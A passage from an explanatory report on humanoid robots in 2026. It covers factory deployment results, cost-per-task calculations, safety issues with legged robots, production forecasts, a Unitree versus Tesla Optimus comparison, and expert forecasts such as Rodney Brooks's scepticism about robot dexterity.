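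The other large source of demand is the Chinese state. National, provincial and local governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, compared with $62 million a year earlier, according to SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation based on nearly 1,000 tenders. SAG's forecasts for 2026 imply an average price of about $27,000. At that price, all the humanoids shipped in those six months would have been worth about $510 million. State buyers may therefore account for a large part of the market, although the $230 million also covers training systems and demonstration projects.

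Some of this demand is circular, because governments buy humanoids to produce the data that might make humanoids useful. At a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, people wearing headsets steer UBTech robots through tasks such as sorting crates and packaging noodles. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. Three staff members told Reuters the centre had no clear way to make a profit.

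Private manufacturers have another motive that has little to do with productivity. Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, said they were ordering robots to avoid falling behind competitors, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). These orders could stop quickly if none of the manufacturers saved money by using robots.

### How well do they work in factories and shops?

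The best published results come from Agibot's G2, which has two arms and a wheeled base. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight G2s worked on a tablet inspection line at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang. They loaded and unloaded test stations and sorted good tablets from defective ones. According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026), Agibot reported a 99.99% success rate over 64,828 tasks, which works out to about six failures.

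The speed is harder to judge. Each robot did about 1,350 tasks a day, which is one every 64 seconds if it worked around the clock, or one every 27 seconds if it worked a ten-hour shift. Agibot has not disclosed how long the robots took to recover from faults or how many engineers supported them.

At a car-parts plant owned by Joyson, a G2 averaged 15.28 seconds per cycle, compared with the line's previous average of 18. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports an improvement of roughly one-third for what is probably the same line, but that figure is based on the robot's fastest time. Its average time gives about 18% more output.

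Joyson's robot succeeded about 99% of the time, which still requires someone nearby to deal with failures. A robot that completes a cycle every 15.28 seconds makes about 236 attempts an hour, so a 1% failure rate means more than two failures an hour. At 99.99%, the same robot would fail about once every 42 hours, and one technician could look after many robots.

DexForce, a start-up in Shenzhen, has had humanoids packing phones into boxes at a Lens Technology factory since early 2026. A company official said the robots worked to within millimetres and could detect and correct a phone lying at an angle, but she gave no speed, error rate or hours, according to CTech's *China’s humanoid robot race is moving from demos to deployment*. Lens is an investor in DexForce, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese startup DexForce trains humanoid robots using virtual data to slash costs* (2026), so its use of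 the robots is weaker evidence than an order from an unconnected customer would be. Lens also plans to install dozens of Agibot's G2 robots on phone-testing lines.

Other deployments show how widely performance varies:

- **Boxes and inspection.** UBTech said in January that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at some tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It hoped to reach 80% by 2027.
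- **Crates.** A member of staff at the Liuzhou centre put its robots at 20% of a person's speed or output on simple tasks.
- **Medicines.** Galbot's pharmacy robots take about a minute to fetch an item and succeed more than 95% of the time, the company says. It has not timed them against people.
- **Fabric.** Aitu, which makes sewing robots, reports 97% success at separating pieces of cloth, for one product category and one type of fabric.
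- **Parcels.** Robotera has more than 100 sorting robots in 15 warehouses.
- **Housework.** X Square Robot's longest home trial has lasted one month. A customer who tried a cleaning robot in Beijing got a human cleaner with it, as Chan (2026), in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, reports.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies that make or use the robots. UBTech's and Liuzhou's are the most believable, because neither had much to gain from reporting a low number.

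Humanoids in factories also compete with ordinary robot arms, which are usually faster and cheaper. Geely, which tested UBTech's humanoids at a car plant in Ningbo, told Reuters that arms and automated vehicles still handled all key tasks on the assembly line. Humanoids make more sense where products change often. Phone makers, for example, introduce new models so quickly that fixed machinery soon needs rebuilding. A robot that could switch models without new equipment would be valuable there, but it would lose much of that advantage if it had to be retrained for every new phone, which is why Wang's second obstacle matters so much.

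Wang's view that services will come first has some support. Robots that guide visitors rarely have to pick anything up, and they can walk slowly without losing a museum money. Guiding and entertainment were the most common uses shown at Unitree's October conference, according to 极客公园. SAG, however, sees manufacturing, logistics and other controlled settings as the main route to large sales. The disagreement depends partly on which services Wang means. Greeting customers is easier than factory work, but stocking shelves may be harder, because a shop stocks thousands of products and has people walking through it. *Exit Stage Left* (The World of Chinese, 2026) describes Galbot's robot in a Beijing convenience store fetching drinks and sausages but struggling with a bag of crisps.

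### What does one task cost?

A simple calculation shows what would have to improve. Suppose that a factory wants a robot to move parts from a tray into a machine. The first and fourth of these assumptions come from published figures, and the rest are invented:

1. The robot costs $46,000. This is Morgan Stanley's estimate of the average price in 2025, which Chan reports.
2. It lasts three years and works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for a total of 14,400 hours.
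3. Repairs, batteries and electricity cost $26,000 over the three years.
4. It works at 40% of a person's speed, the middle of UBTech's range.
5. For every hour it works, it needs 15 minutes of attention from a technician who costs $10 an hour.
6. A worker costs $6 an hour and moves 100 parts in that time.

The robot and its upkeep cost $72,000 ÷ 14,400 = $5 an hour. Supervision adds $2.50. The robot moves 40 parts an hour, so each part costs

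($5 + $2.50) ÷ 40 = 18.8 cents.

The worker costs 6 cents per part. The table changes the assumptions.

| Change | Cost per part |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8 cents |
| The robot lasts one year instead of three | 34.7 cents |
| The robot costs $23,000, Unitree's 2025 average | 14.8 cents |
| Supervision falls to 3 minutes an hour | 13.8 cents |
| Speed rises to 80% of a person's | 9.4 cents |
| 80% speed and 3 minutes of supervision | 6.9 cents |
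| 80% speed, 3 minutes of supervision and a price of $23,000 | 4.9 cents |

Speed matters most, because a faster robot spreads its costs over more parts. A lower price helps much less. Even if the factory got the robot free, upkeep and supervision would still cost 10.8 cents per part. This is a problem for Unitree, whose main advantage is building robots cheaply. It needs better AI, its own or someone else's, before low prices can win it much factory work.

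The calculation leaves out retraining. If an engineer paid $20 an hour needs two 40-hour weeks to teach the robot a new part, that costs $1,600. A robot moving 40 parts an hour handles 16,000 in a 25-day month. If the part changes every month, retraining adds 10 cents to the cost of each one. If 20 identical robots can share the new policy, it adds half a cent. Retraining is a much smaller obstacle for a large factory than for a small workshop, provided a policy trained on one robot works on the others.

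High wages make the robot more competitive, though not immediately. If the worker costs $30 an hour and the technician $50, moving a part costs 30 cents by hand and about 44 cents by robot. Cutting supervision to 3 minutes lowers the robot's cost to 19 cents. Wages like these are common in the United States, but the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026. According to TechRepublic, the ban does not affect models that American regulators had already authorised.

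Robots may become profitable sooner in dangerous work. State Grid, China's power utility, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs for maintenance and inspections. State media reported that each unit would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour. A $46,000 robot that really saved that much would pay for itself in five to eight months, but only if it could work without someone standing next to it.

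### Hands, batteries and wear

A robot's hand limits which jobs it can take. Five-fingered hands costing up to 10,000 yuan are popular with customers who want their robots to look good while dancing, but they aren't good enough for factory work, according to Global Neighbours' *Humanoid Robots Need a Job*. UBTech's Walker needed a person to change its hand between tasks, and the company hoped to develop a multifunctional hand this year. In its pharmacies, Galbot uses a gripper and a suction cup instead of fingers. These work for boxes and bottles, but a robot with tools for one kind of object is less general-purpose than its human shape suggests.

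Batteries are improving. Unitree introduced the H2-X, a 65-kilogram humanoid, on 21 October 2026, and says it can stand for up to eight hours on a charge. 极客公园 reports a battery life of about three hours for the earlier H2. Standing uses less power than carrying boxes, so the H2-X may not last a full working shift. Agibot's G2 has two batteries that can be changed while it is running and can drive itself to a charging dock.

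Wear could matter more than battery life, as the second row of the table shows. Continuous work strains a robot's joints and heats its motors, while dust and reflections interfere with its cameras. A research robot that walks for an hour a day might take years to log the hours a factory robot works in three months. Sales to laboratories are therefore weak evidence that a humanoid would survive on a production line, and a six-day run like Agibot's is too short to show whether it would.

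### What happens when a balancing robot stops?

An ordinary robot arm stands on a fixed base, so if someone comes too close, a safety system can cut the power or apply the brakes and the arm stays where it is. A legged humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If the safety system cuts their power, the robot may fall on the person the system was meant to protect. Leaving the power on is no safer if the fault is in the software that moves the legs.

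The robot could kneel or sit down before it shuts off, but this takes time and needs working motors and sensors. Engineers could also keep people at a distance, which works in a fenced part of a factory but not in a home. A safety standard for these robots would have to specify how they should stop, how far they may fall and how close people may come. People's Daily Online reports that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes humanoids more expensive to install in factories, since each customer has to work out such details again.

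Wheeled robots avoid much of this problem because they can stop without falling over, as long as the base is wide and heavy enough. The G2, Galbot's pharmacy robot and Robotera's parcel sorter all have wheeled bases. In the paid handling work humanoids do now, Unitree's great strength, balancing on two legs, is often unnecessary. Legs would be more useful in homes with stairs, but Wang singled out homes as especially challenging for safety.

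A humanoid robot's strength adds to the danger. In Unitree's publicity video, the H2-X dents a car door with one kick and lifts the front of a car. A robot that strong needs very dependable limits on its force before it can help an elderly person out of bed.

Wang gave a milder example in June 2025. A robot that a customer had developed on Unitree's platform had stepped on a little girl's shoe at a public event. It missed her foot and didn't fall, but Wang called the incident a major red flag. It also illustrates the problem of liability. If the girl had been hurt, the fault could have lain with Unitree's motors, the customer's software or whoever let her stand so close. If a robot also takes its instructions from another company's AI model, that company could be at fault too.

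The self-evolving loop would complicate this further. A manufacturer normally sells a machine in the form it tested. If the loop keeps producing new policies, Unitree will need to decide which changes require a new safety test, and record which version each robot was running when an accident happened.

### Could demand reach a million in the first year?

Wang told CCTV that demand for robots might be on the order of a million in the first year after physical AI breaks through. A million would be about 17 times the 60,000 humanoids SAG expects companies to ship in 2026, and 20 times Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000. An official at China's industry ministry said in July that the country would build more than 100,000 this year.

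Most analysts don't expect the market to reach that size until 2030 or later. SAG and IDC both forecast about half a million shipments worldwide in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China, not counting robots that companies build for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million worldwide. Wang was describing what would follow a breakthrough, so these forecasts can't refute him, but they show how large a jump he has in mind.

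Factories might be able to build a million robots sooner than the analysts expect. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times those of a year earlier. If annual shipments grew at that rate from 60,000 in 2026, they would reach about 220,000 in 2027 and 830,000 in 2028. Companies are already adding capacity. The component maker Lingyi iTech opened a plant in Beijing in May with an initial target of 10,000 robots a year and plans for 500,000 by 2030.

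It is less clear who would buy them. A robot that only just met the 80/80 criterion could fail at more than a third of requests overall, and no production line could use it for that range of jobs. It might be good enough for some households, because a slow robot could work while its owners were out, and they could finish what it left undone. A million buyers would be less than 1% of China's hundreds of millions of homes. But SAG doesn't expect household humanoids to reach the mass market within five years, and many parents would worry about having a robot that fails that often around their children.

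A breakthrough that people could see for themselves could therefore bring a million orders in the first year, but it is much less likely that a million robots would be doing paid work within that year. ChatGPT spread quickly because anyone with a browser could try it, whereas a robot buyer has to spend thousands of dollars, wait for delivery and find out whether the machine is safe in their home.

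### What would ten million robots a year require?

Wang thinks widespread use requires ten million robots a year, but he didn't say when factories, shops and homes would need that many. If shipments doubled every year from 60,000, they would reach ten million in about 2034, which fits his estimate that widespread use will come five to ten years after a breakthrough.

Ten million robots is a reasonable description of widespread use, but it is far more than Unitree can make today. Ten million G1s with 29 motorised joints each would need 290 million joint motors. Unitree makes hundreds of thousands a year. Even if that means nearly a million, the industry would need about 300 times as many.

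Wang also expects large-scale deployment to increase demand for server clusters and chips. The size of the increase depends mainly on where the AI runs. Suppose robots last three years, so 30 million are in service at once, and a third of them are working at any moment. Those ten million robots would need a million server chips if each chip can control ten robots, or ten million if each can control only one. Running the AI inside the robot would reduce the need for servers, but every robot would then need its own powerful chip, which would raise its price and drain its battery faster.

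Today's general-purpose models use far too much computing for this. In the Galbot team's tests, GPT-6 Astra and a robot policy together used 26 million tokens per successful task. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost $13, more than 200 times the worker's cost per part in the example. The test tasks were harder than moving a part into a machine, and token prices may fall a lot. But at anything close to $13 a task, a robot maker could afford to use the large model only occasionally, to plan a job or sort out a failure, and would need a much smaller model to do the work.

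## How do Unitree and Tesla's Optimus compare?

Unitree is far ahead of Tesla in making and selling humanoid robots. Tesla has much more money and owns factories where it can put its robot, Optimus, to work. Neither company has yet shown that its humanoids can do useful work reliably.

On 21 October 2026, Unitree released a video of the H2-X. A few hours later, Tesla told investors that it had begun producing Optimus but would not deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027.

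### What did Unitree show?

The H2-X is 170 centimetres tall and weighs 65 kilograms, slightly smaller than the H2. In the video, it dents a car door, lifts the front of a car, does flying kicks, jumps from a platform about 4 metres high and shields a person from an attack. Unitree intends the robot for security and emergency rescue, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

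Those jobs require much more than strength. CCTV pointed out that a security or rescue robot would have to assess the scene and act on its own judgement. 凤凰网科技's *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护* (2026) warned that the video was not evidence of this ability.

The next day, the H2-X fell during a live kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou. It failed to land a side flip and lost part of a leg, Global Times reports. One fall is weak evidence of how often the robot fails, and Unitree had not yet put it into mass production. But a rescue robot has to survive falls, because it will work on rubble and wet roads.

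Unitree has not announced a price or sales date for the H2-X, and the robot's eight-hour battery life applies only to standing (Free Press Journal, *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'*, 2026).

### What did Musk say?

In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had started early production of Optimus in Fremont, California. Most of a line designed for a million robots a year was in place, but Musk expected it to take at least a year to reach that rate because parts of the design were still changing.

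Musk named the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems. He thought Tesla would solve them around the end of 2027 and could then deliver Optimus to other companies, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) adds that investors should not expect large sales in 2027.

The hand is the hardest part of the hardware. Its fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and Musk noted that a robot's skin can't heal like a person's. A Tesla engineer said the custom gears also raised doubts about reliability.

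Musk said Optimus must not wear out after a month. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a pair of hands costs $3,000 and the robot works 16 hours a day, 25 days a month. If the hands last one month, they cost

$3,000 ÷ 400 hours = $7.50 an hour.

That is more than the factory worker's $6 an hour in the earlier cost example. If the hands last a year, they cost about 63 cents an hour.

Musk also said no other company was close to Tesla. But Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along.

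### The two companies side by side

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Delivered" robots have reached customers, and "produced" robots have left the production line. "Planned" figures are a company's own targets, and "estimated" figures come from outside analysts.

| | Unitree | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Main robots | G1 (1.3 m), H2 (1.8 m) and H2-X (1.7 m, not yet in mass production in October) | Optimus V3, not yet unveiled |
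| Price | G1 from about $15,000 (list price) or about $27,300 before tax (estimated) | Not on sale |
| Units so far | 10,000 to 20,000 G1s (produced); 5,511 humanoids of all models in 2025 (delivered) | Number produced undisclosed; none delivered to outside customers |
| Units to come | H2-X: no figure | 10,000 to 20,000 for training (planned); about 100,000 in 2027 (estimated) |
| Customers | Mostly researchers, developers and performers | Tesla itself; other companies from about the end of 2027 (planned) |
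| AI approach | Its own robot models, other companies' large models and the self-evolving loop | Training on human data, then reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robots |
| Hands | Gripper or robotic hands, depending on the version | Tendon-driven hand with custom gears, still changing |
| Factory use | More than 250 robots in jobs of all kinds in June 2026 (estimated) | None doing useful factory work in January 2026, by Musk's account |
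| Stated target | A robot that tidies an unfamiliar room, perhaps in 2027 (a hope, not a plan) | 20,000 robots a week in Fremont, in late 2027 at the earliest (planned) |

### How many robots has each company built?

According to 极客公园, Wang said at the Hangzhou conference that Unitree had produced about 10,000 to 20,000 G1s, and called the G1 the world's most-shipped humanoid model. The range is believable, though wide for a company that must know its own production. Unitree delivered about 5,900 humanoids of all models from 2023 to 2025 and had built some 11,000 G1s by May 2026, which suggests it has made roughly 1,000 a month this year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 16,000 by late October, near the middle of Wang's range.

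His figure counts robots that have left the production line, so it may include some that Unitree hasn't sold.

Tesla gives no comparable number. The factory capacity table in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) had a dash for Optimus and listed both of its production lines as under construction. According to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, the third-quarter report said that the first production-quality robots had come off the Fremont line. But the report still left the capacity blank and gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus.

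The best-known outside estimate is from the Chinese broker Kaiyuan Securities, which expected suppliers to be able to provide core parts for 2,000 to 2,500 Optimus robots a week by the end of October and forecast about 100,000 robots in 2027, 财联社 reports. Some headlines about Tesla's production may be based on the weekly figure, but it measures how much suppliers could make, not how many robots Tesla assembles.

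The two Kaiyuan figures are consistent with each other, since parts for 2,000 to 2,500 robots a week would be enough for 104,000 to 130,000 a year. They are less consistent with Tesla's reported plans. According to a Wallstreetcn headline of 25 September, Tesla had raised its Optimus capacity tenfold and was aiming for 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If so, suppliers were preparing to make at least twice as many parts as Tesla needed, which is possible if they expected rapid growth in 2027.

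Tesla also needs more than the core parts to complete a robot. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said the slowest one to produce would limit the production rate. If Tesla had enough motors for 2,500 robots a week but enough reliable hands for only 200, it could finish only 200 a week.

To build 100,000 robots in 2027, Tesla would need to average about 1,900 a week. It could do that if it reached 1,000 a week this winter and 3,000 a week by the end of next year. But it would have almost no one to sell them to before the end of 2027, so nearly all of the forecast output would have to go to its own factories and training centres rather than to customers.

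### Why does Unitree sell robots that aren't finished?

Unitree sells robot hardware now and lets its customers work out what to do with it. Developers at the Hangzhou conference had taught its robots to juggle a diabolo and play kendama, a Japanese cup-and-ball game. One company had given humanoids faces that could change expression, for use in care homes and on guided tours. Another had fitted robot dogs with laser sensors to patrol housing estates at night, with a human operator who could take over in an emergency. Unitree also launched a developer competition with tens of millions of yuan in prizes.

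Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) make the best case for this approach in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*. They compare Unitree with the drone maker DJI, whose first Phantom drone sold for $679 in 2013. It had no built-in camera and a flight time of ten minutes, but hobbyists bought it, and the sales paid for better models that professionals could use for filming and surveying. Unitree has already done something similar with robot dogs, cutting its entry price from $45,000 in 2018 to about $1,600 today.

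Unitree's joint motors are central to its low costs. Motors and gearboxes account for 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Many makers pair a small motor with a complex gearbox that multiplies its turning force 30 times or more. Unitree pairs a stronger motor with a simple gearbox that multiplies the force less than 20 times, which can be up to 80% cheaper.

The drawback is heat. With less help from the gearbox, the motor needs more electric current, and

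heat ∝ current² × resistance.

Doubling a motor's current produces four times as much heat. An early G1 could hold 2 or 3 kilograms with bent arms for only two or three minutes, then needed at least half an hour to cool, so it could do that kind of work for less than a tenth of the day.

Unitree has since used denser copper windings, which lower resistance, and probably smoother magnets, which waste less current. In October 2025 it added cooling around the pelvis. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe the G1 is becoming good enough for some paid work, but had not seen endurance tests.

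They estimate that Unitree earns a gross margin of 67% on a G1 sold for $27,300, so each one costs about $9,000 to make. That price is probably for a better-equipped version than the cheapest G1, and they had heard of deals well below $20,000. At that margin, Unitree could cut prices a long way without losing money on each robot.

Selling early has also made the G1 a common research platform. Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds. Apple's researchers developed HALO on a G1 and found out what the robot could do, without Unitree having to pay for the work. Rivals can read the resulting papers, but they would have to adapt the software to use it on their own robots.

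The comparison with DJI has a weakness. Once a drone could carry a steady camera, it was useful, because a person flew it and chose what to film. A humanoid with better motors still needs AI that can handle unfamiliar tasks, and Unitree can't get that just by making more robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that more than 250 robots were in paid work, equal to only about one in 40 of the roughly 10,000 humanoids Unitree had shipped by then.

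### Why does Tesla keep Optimus to itself?

Tesla wants to make Optimus useful in its own factories before selling the robot. This lets Tesla choose the easiest jobs, rearrange a workstation to suit the robot and have its engineers nearby when something breaks. If a robot fails, Tesla loses some production but not a customer.

Tesla also plans to use the robots as a source of data. Musk said Tesla's cars record huge amounts of driving, but Optimus has no such fleet. Tesla therefore intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise a wide range of tasks in an "Optimus Academy". They will learn first from recordings of people, then by reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robots.

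Unitree has already produced about as many G1s as Tesla wants robots for its academy, but has sold most of them to customers who may never share their recordings. Tesla would own all its robots and their recordings. If 10,000 of them practised for ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours daily. Wang Xiaogang estimated in March that the whole industry had about that many hours, and Unitree trained WLA-1.0 on 2,500.

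The academy would help most if Tesla kept changing the rooms, objects and tasks, because the quantity of data alone would not be enough. The first robots also have to last long enough to practise, so Tesla has to solve the reliability problem before it can collect the data.

Tesla can afford to try, with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. That is about 50 times what Unitree raised on the stock market. Even if each robot cost $50,000, an academy of 20,000 would cost only $1 billion. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research in the third quarter, roughly 28 times Unitree's entire revenue, although that included work on cars and chips.

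Tesla also made more than 464,000 cars that quarter, so it knows how to run a large production line. The American ban on new Chinese humanoids protects it at home from some of its cheapest competitors.

The case against Tesla is mainly its record. Musk has set ambitious targets for Optimus before, and Tesla has missed most of those that have come due:

| When Musk set the target | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
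|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Build 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | Unveil V3 in February or March 2026 | Missed |
| October 2025 | Have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Mostly installed, but at least a year from full speed |
| October 2026 | Release a video of unscripted tasks in one or two months | Due by about 21 December |
| October 2026 | Start outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Open |

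*Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026) gives the first of these targets and also reports Musk's admission in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful factory work. The investment platform Longport gives a lower target of 5,000 for 2025, followed by 50,000 in 2026, and says Musk reportedly dropped the 2025 target because of trouble with the hands. *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (Tesla North, 2025) gives the targets from October 2025.

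Keeping robots inside the company has another drawback. Unitree's customers have been finding faults in its robots for years, and they stop buying if a robot isn't worth the money. Tesla's factories can keep using Optimus even if a person or an ordinary robot arm would be cheaper. Outside orders will be better evidence that Optimus saves money than the number of robots working in Fremont.

### What has happened since October?

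Tesla had not unveiled Optimus V3 by early December. Pictures of what may be the new robot leaked in September, according to Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026). The broker CITIC Securities expected a launch in the fourth quarter. But Musk gave no date at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, when V3 was about eight months late, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

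The delay is odd because Tesla is already producing robots in Fremont. In July, its managers said the Fremont line was for Optimus 3 and that a line in Texas would make Optimus 3's successor at up to ten million a year (transcript in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). Tesla is therefore probably making Optimus 3 robots before it has shown the model to the public.

At the annual meeting, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Some Chinese reports misprint the date as the fourth quarter of 2026. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, notes that Musk still didn't say how many robots "at scale" meant and that the date matches the one from October, which means the timetable has not slipped again.

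Musk added that mass-producing the robot was at least ten times harder than designing it. He also expects Optimus to bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run. Like Wang, he has a large financial stake in investors' belief in humanoids, so his caution about 2027 is more convincing than his long-term optimism.

The main news about Optimus's AI was "Groktimus", which Musk demonstrated at the start of December by having it play a computer game live. It combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok, the AI model from Musk's company SpaceX. 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, describes the demonstration as a display of general control technology for Optimus and reports calls for outside verification.

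A game is a useful test of fast reactions, which GPT-6 Astra lacks when it controls a robot. But a game carries out every command exactly, and nothing in it slips or wears out, so Groktimus could play perfectly and still be unable to pick up a mug. A game also doesn't address the problem with the hands.

If Groktimus does work on robots, Tesla will have a close partner for the large model. Unitree has no such sister company and used OpenAI's GPT-6 for the painting and Go demonstration that Wang described in October. Tesla and SpaceX have discussed a merger but had not agreed on one by the December meeting.

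### What do comparisons based on videos leave out?

Many press comparisons rely on video clips of the two robots. This favours Unitree, which publishes videos often, while Tesla has rarely shown Optimus handling objects since the first prototype, as 胡 notes. The lack of videos may mean that Optimus can't do much, or only that Tesla prefers not to show what it can do.

Clips also tend to feature acrobatics. The H2-X's jump from a 4-metre platform severely tests balance and joint strength, but Tesla's main difficulty is with Optimus's fingers. Optimus could be worse than Unitree's robots at kicks and flips and still be the better factory worker if its hands proved more durable.

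Viewers of humanoid demonstrations often can't tell who or what is controlling the robot. Free Press Journal found it unclear whether the H2-X was acting by itself, following a programmed routine or being controlled by a remote operator. Musk similarly complained in October that many impressive humanoid demonstrations were scripted and would not work in the real world. The same question will apply to his own promised video. To answer it, Tesla could let outsiders choose the tasks and film every attempt without cuts.

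In Unitree's video, the H2-X landed its jump from the platform and stood up again. The robot broke its leg on stage the next day, when Unitree had no chance to film a second take.

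## Do other roboticists expect a breakthrough by 2027?

Some do, but the forecast closest to Wang's comes from another company head who would profit from a breakthrough. The best-known sceptic, the American roboticist Rodney Brooks, expects robots' hands to remain far worse than people's beyond 2036.

### Who else has given a date?

Wang Xiaogang, chairman of Ace Robotics, told Reuters in August 2026 that he expected embodied AI's ChatGPT moment by the end of 2027 (Chen, 2026). He thought broad commercial use would take another four to five years, until 2031 or 2032. His forecast has barely changed since March, when he said the industry needed about two more years.

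Wang Xingxing expects the breakthrough to come mainly from general-purpose models such as GPT-6, and Wang Xiaogang from world models trained on recordings of people at work. Ace fits production-line workers with lightweight sensors and expects to collect tens of millions of hours of recordings within two years. That quantity is plausible, since 5,000 workers wearing the sensors eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could record 20 million hours in that time. It is less certain that robots can learn enough from human movements.

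Wang Xiaogang set no success rate for his "ChatGPT moment", so people could more easily claim it had arrived than they could with Wang Xingxing's. Wang Xiaogang's commercial plans are easier to check. His company, Ace, wants its models in at least 1,000 stores by about August 2027 and in 10,000 a year later. Ace also wants to list on the stock market as soon as the rules allow, which gives him, as chairman, a reason to sound optimistic.

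Wang He, founder of the robot maker Galbot, gave a slightly later date at the World Robot Conference in August. He expects robots to manage 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training around 2028, according to The Next Web. The similar forecasts from these three company heads are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the three follow the same research and compete for the same investors. The Next Web also wondered whether the 80% figure had become an industry talking point.

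Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much more pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it might improve markedly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he stood by his prediction that no robot able to get around almost any American home would go on sale before 2030, or at an affordable price before 2035.

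Brooks thinks his forecasts since 2018 have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. But he grades them himself, and in many of them he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year. Such forecasts come true whenever progress is slow, so they don't show that he can tell when a breakthrough is close.

Some heads of humanoid companies are cautious too. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, who said in late 2025 that humanoids were the right idea but the technology wasn't ready, and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. The head of another humanoid company, however, predicted that 10% of American households would have robots by 2030. That would be roughly 13 million robots, about 26 times the worldwide shipments that SAG and IDC forecast for that year.

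Forecasting sites are less exposed to commercial interests, although their users may know less about robots. In December 2025, the play-money market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* on Manifold put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 49%. The robot would have to do at least five complete household chores, fail no more than 5% of the time and take no more than five times as long as a person. These requirements cover a narrower range of work than Wang's 80/80 criterion but demand much greater reliability.

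On a similar question, 53 forecasters at Metaculus (2024) had a median date of August 2032 in October 2025, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Both estimates are older than GPT-6, so forecasters might now give earlier dates. They had already become more optimistic that a robot that learns new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. The probability on that related Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, rose from about 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. A robot could meet that question's criteria and still be unreliable.

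Small groups of forecasters can also produce implausible numbers. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 people estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for housework before 2031. If shipments of all humanoids grew by the same percentage each year, from 60,000 in 2026 to the 500,000 that SAG and IDC expect in 2030, the five-year total would be only about 1.1 million.

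| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted event | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | A robot meets the 80/80 criterion | 2027 at the earliest |
| Wang Xiaogang, Ace Robotics | August 2026 | ChatGPT moment, without a stated success rate | By the end of 2027 |
| Wang Xiaogang, Ace Robotics | August 2026 | Broad commercial use | 2031 or 2032 |
| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training | About 2028 |
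| Manifold traders | December 2025 | Five household chores with at most 5% failures | 49% chance before 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | A reliable and general household robot | August 2032 (median) |
| Brooks | Mid-2026 | An expensive robot that can get around almost any American home | 2030 at the earliest |
| Brooks | January 2026 | Robots in use whose hands compare well with people's | After 2036 |

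### Why does Brooks think humanoids won't learn dexterity?

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were training robots on the wrong data. Tesla and the American company Figure had both announced plans to teach humanoids largely from video of people using their hands. Brooks thinks no amount of such video will be enough, because it leaves out touch.

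His argument starts with three successes of machine learning in which the data contained the essential information before the learning started. Speech recognition software learned from recordings that engineers had converted into a form developed for telephone networks. People could understand speech in that form, so it must have contained everything a listener needs. Image recognition software learned from pictures that people could interpret, and language models learned from text that people could read.

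People depend on touch, but nobody has a comparable way to record it, send it to someone else and play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

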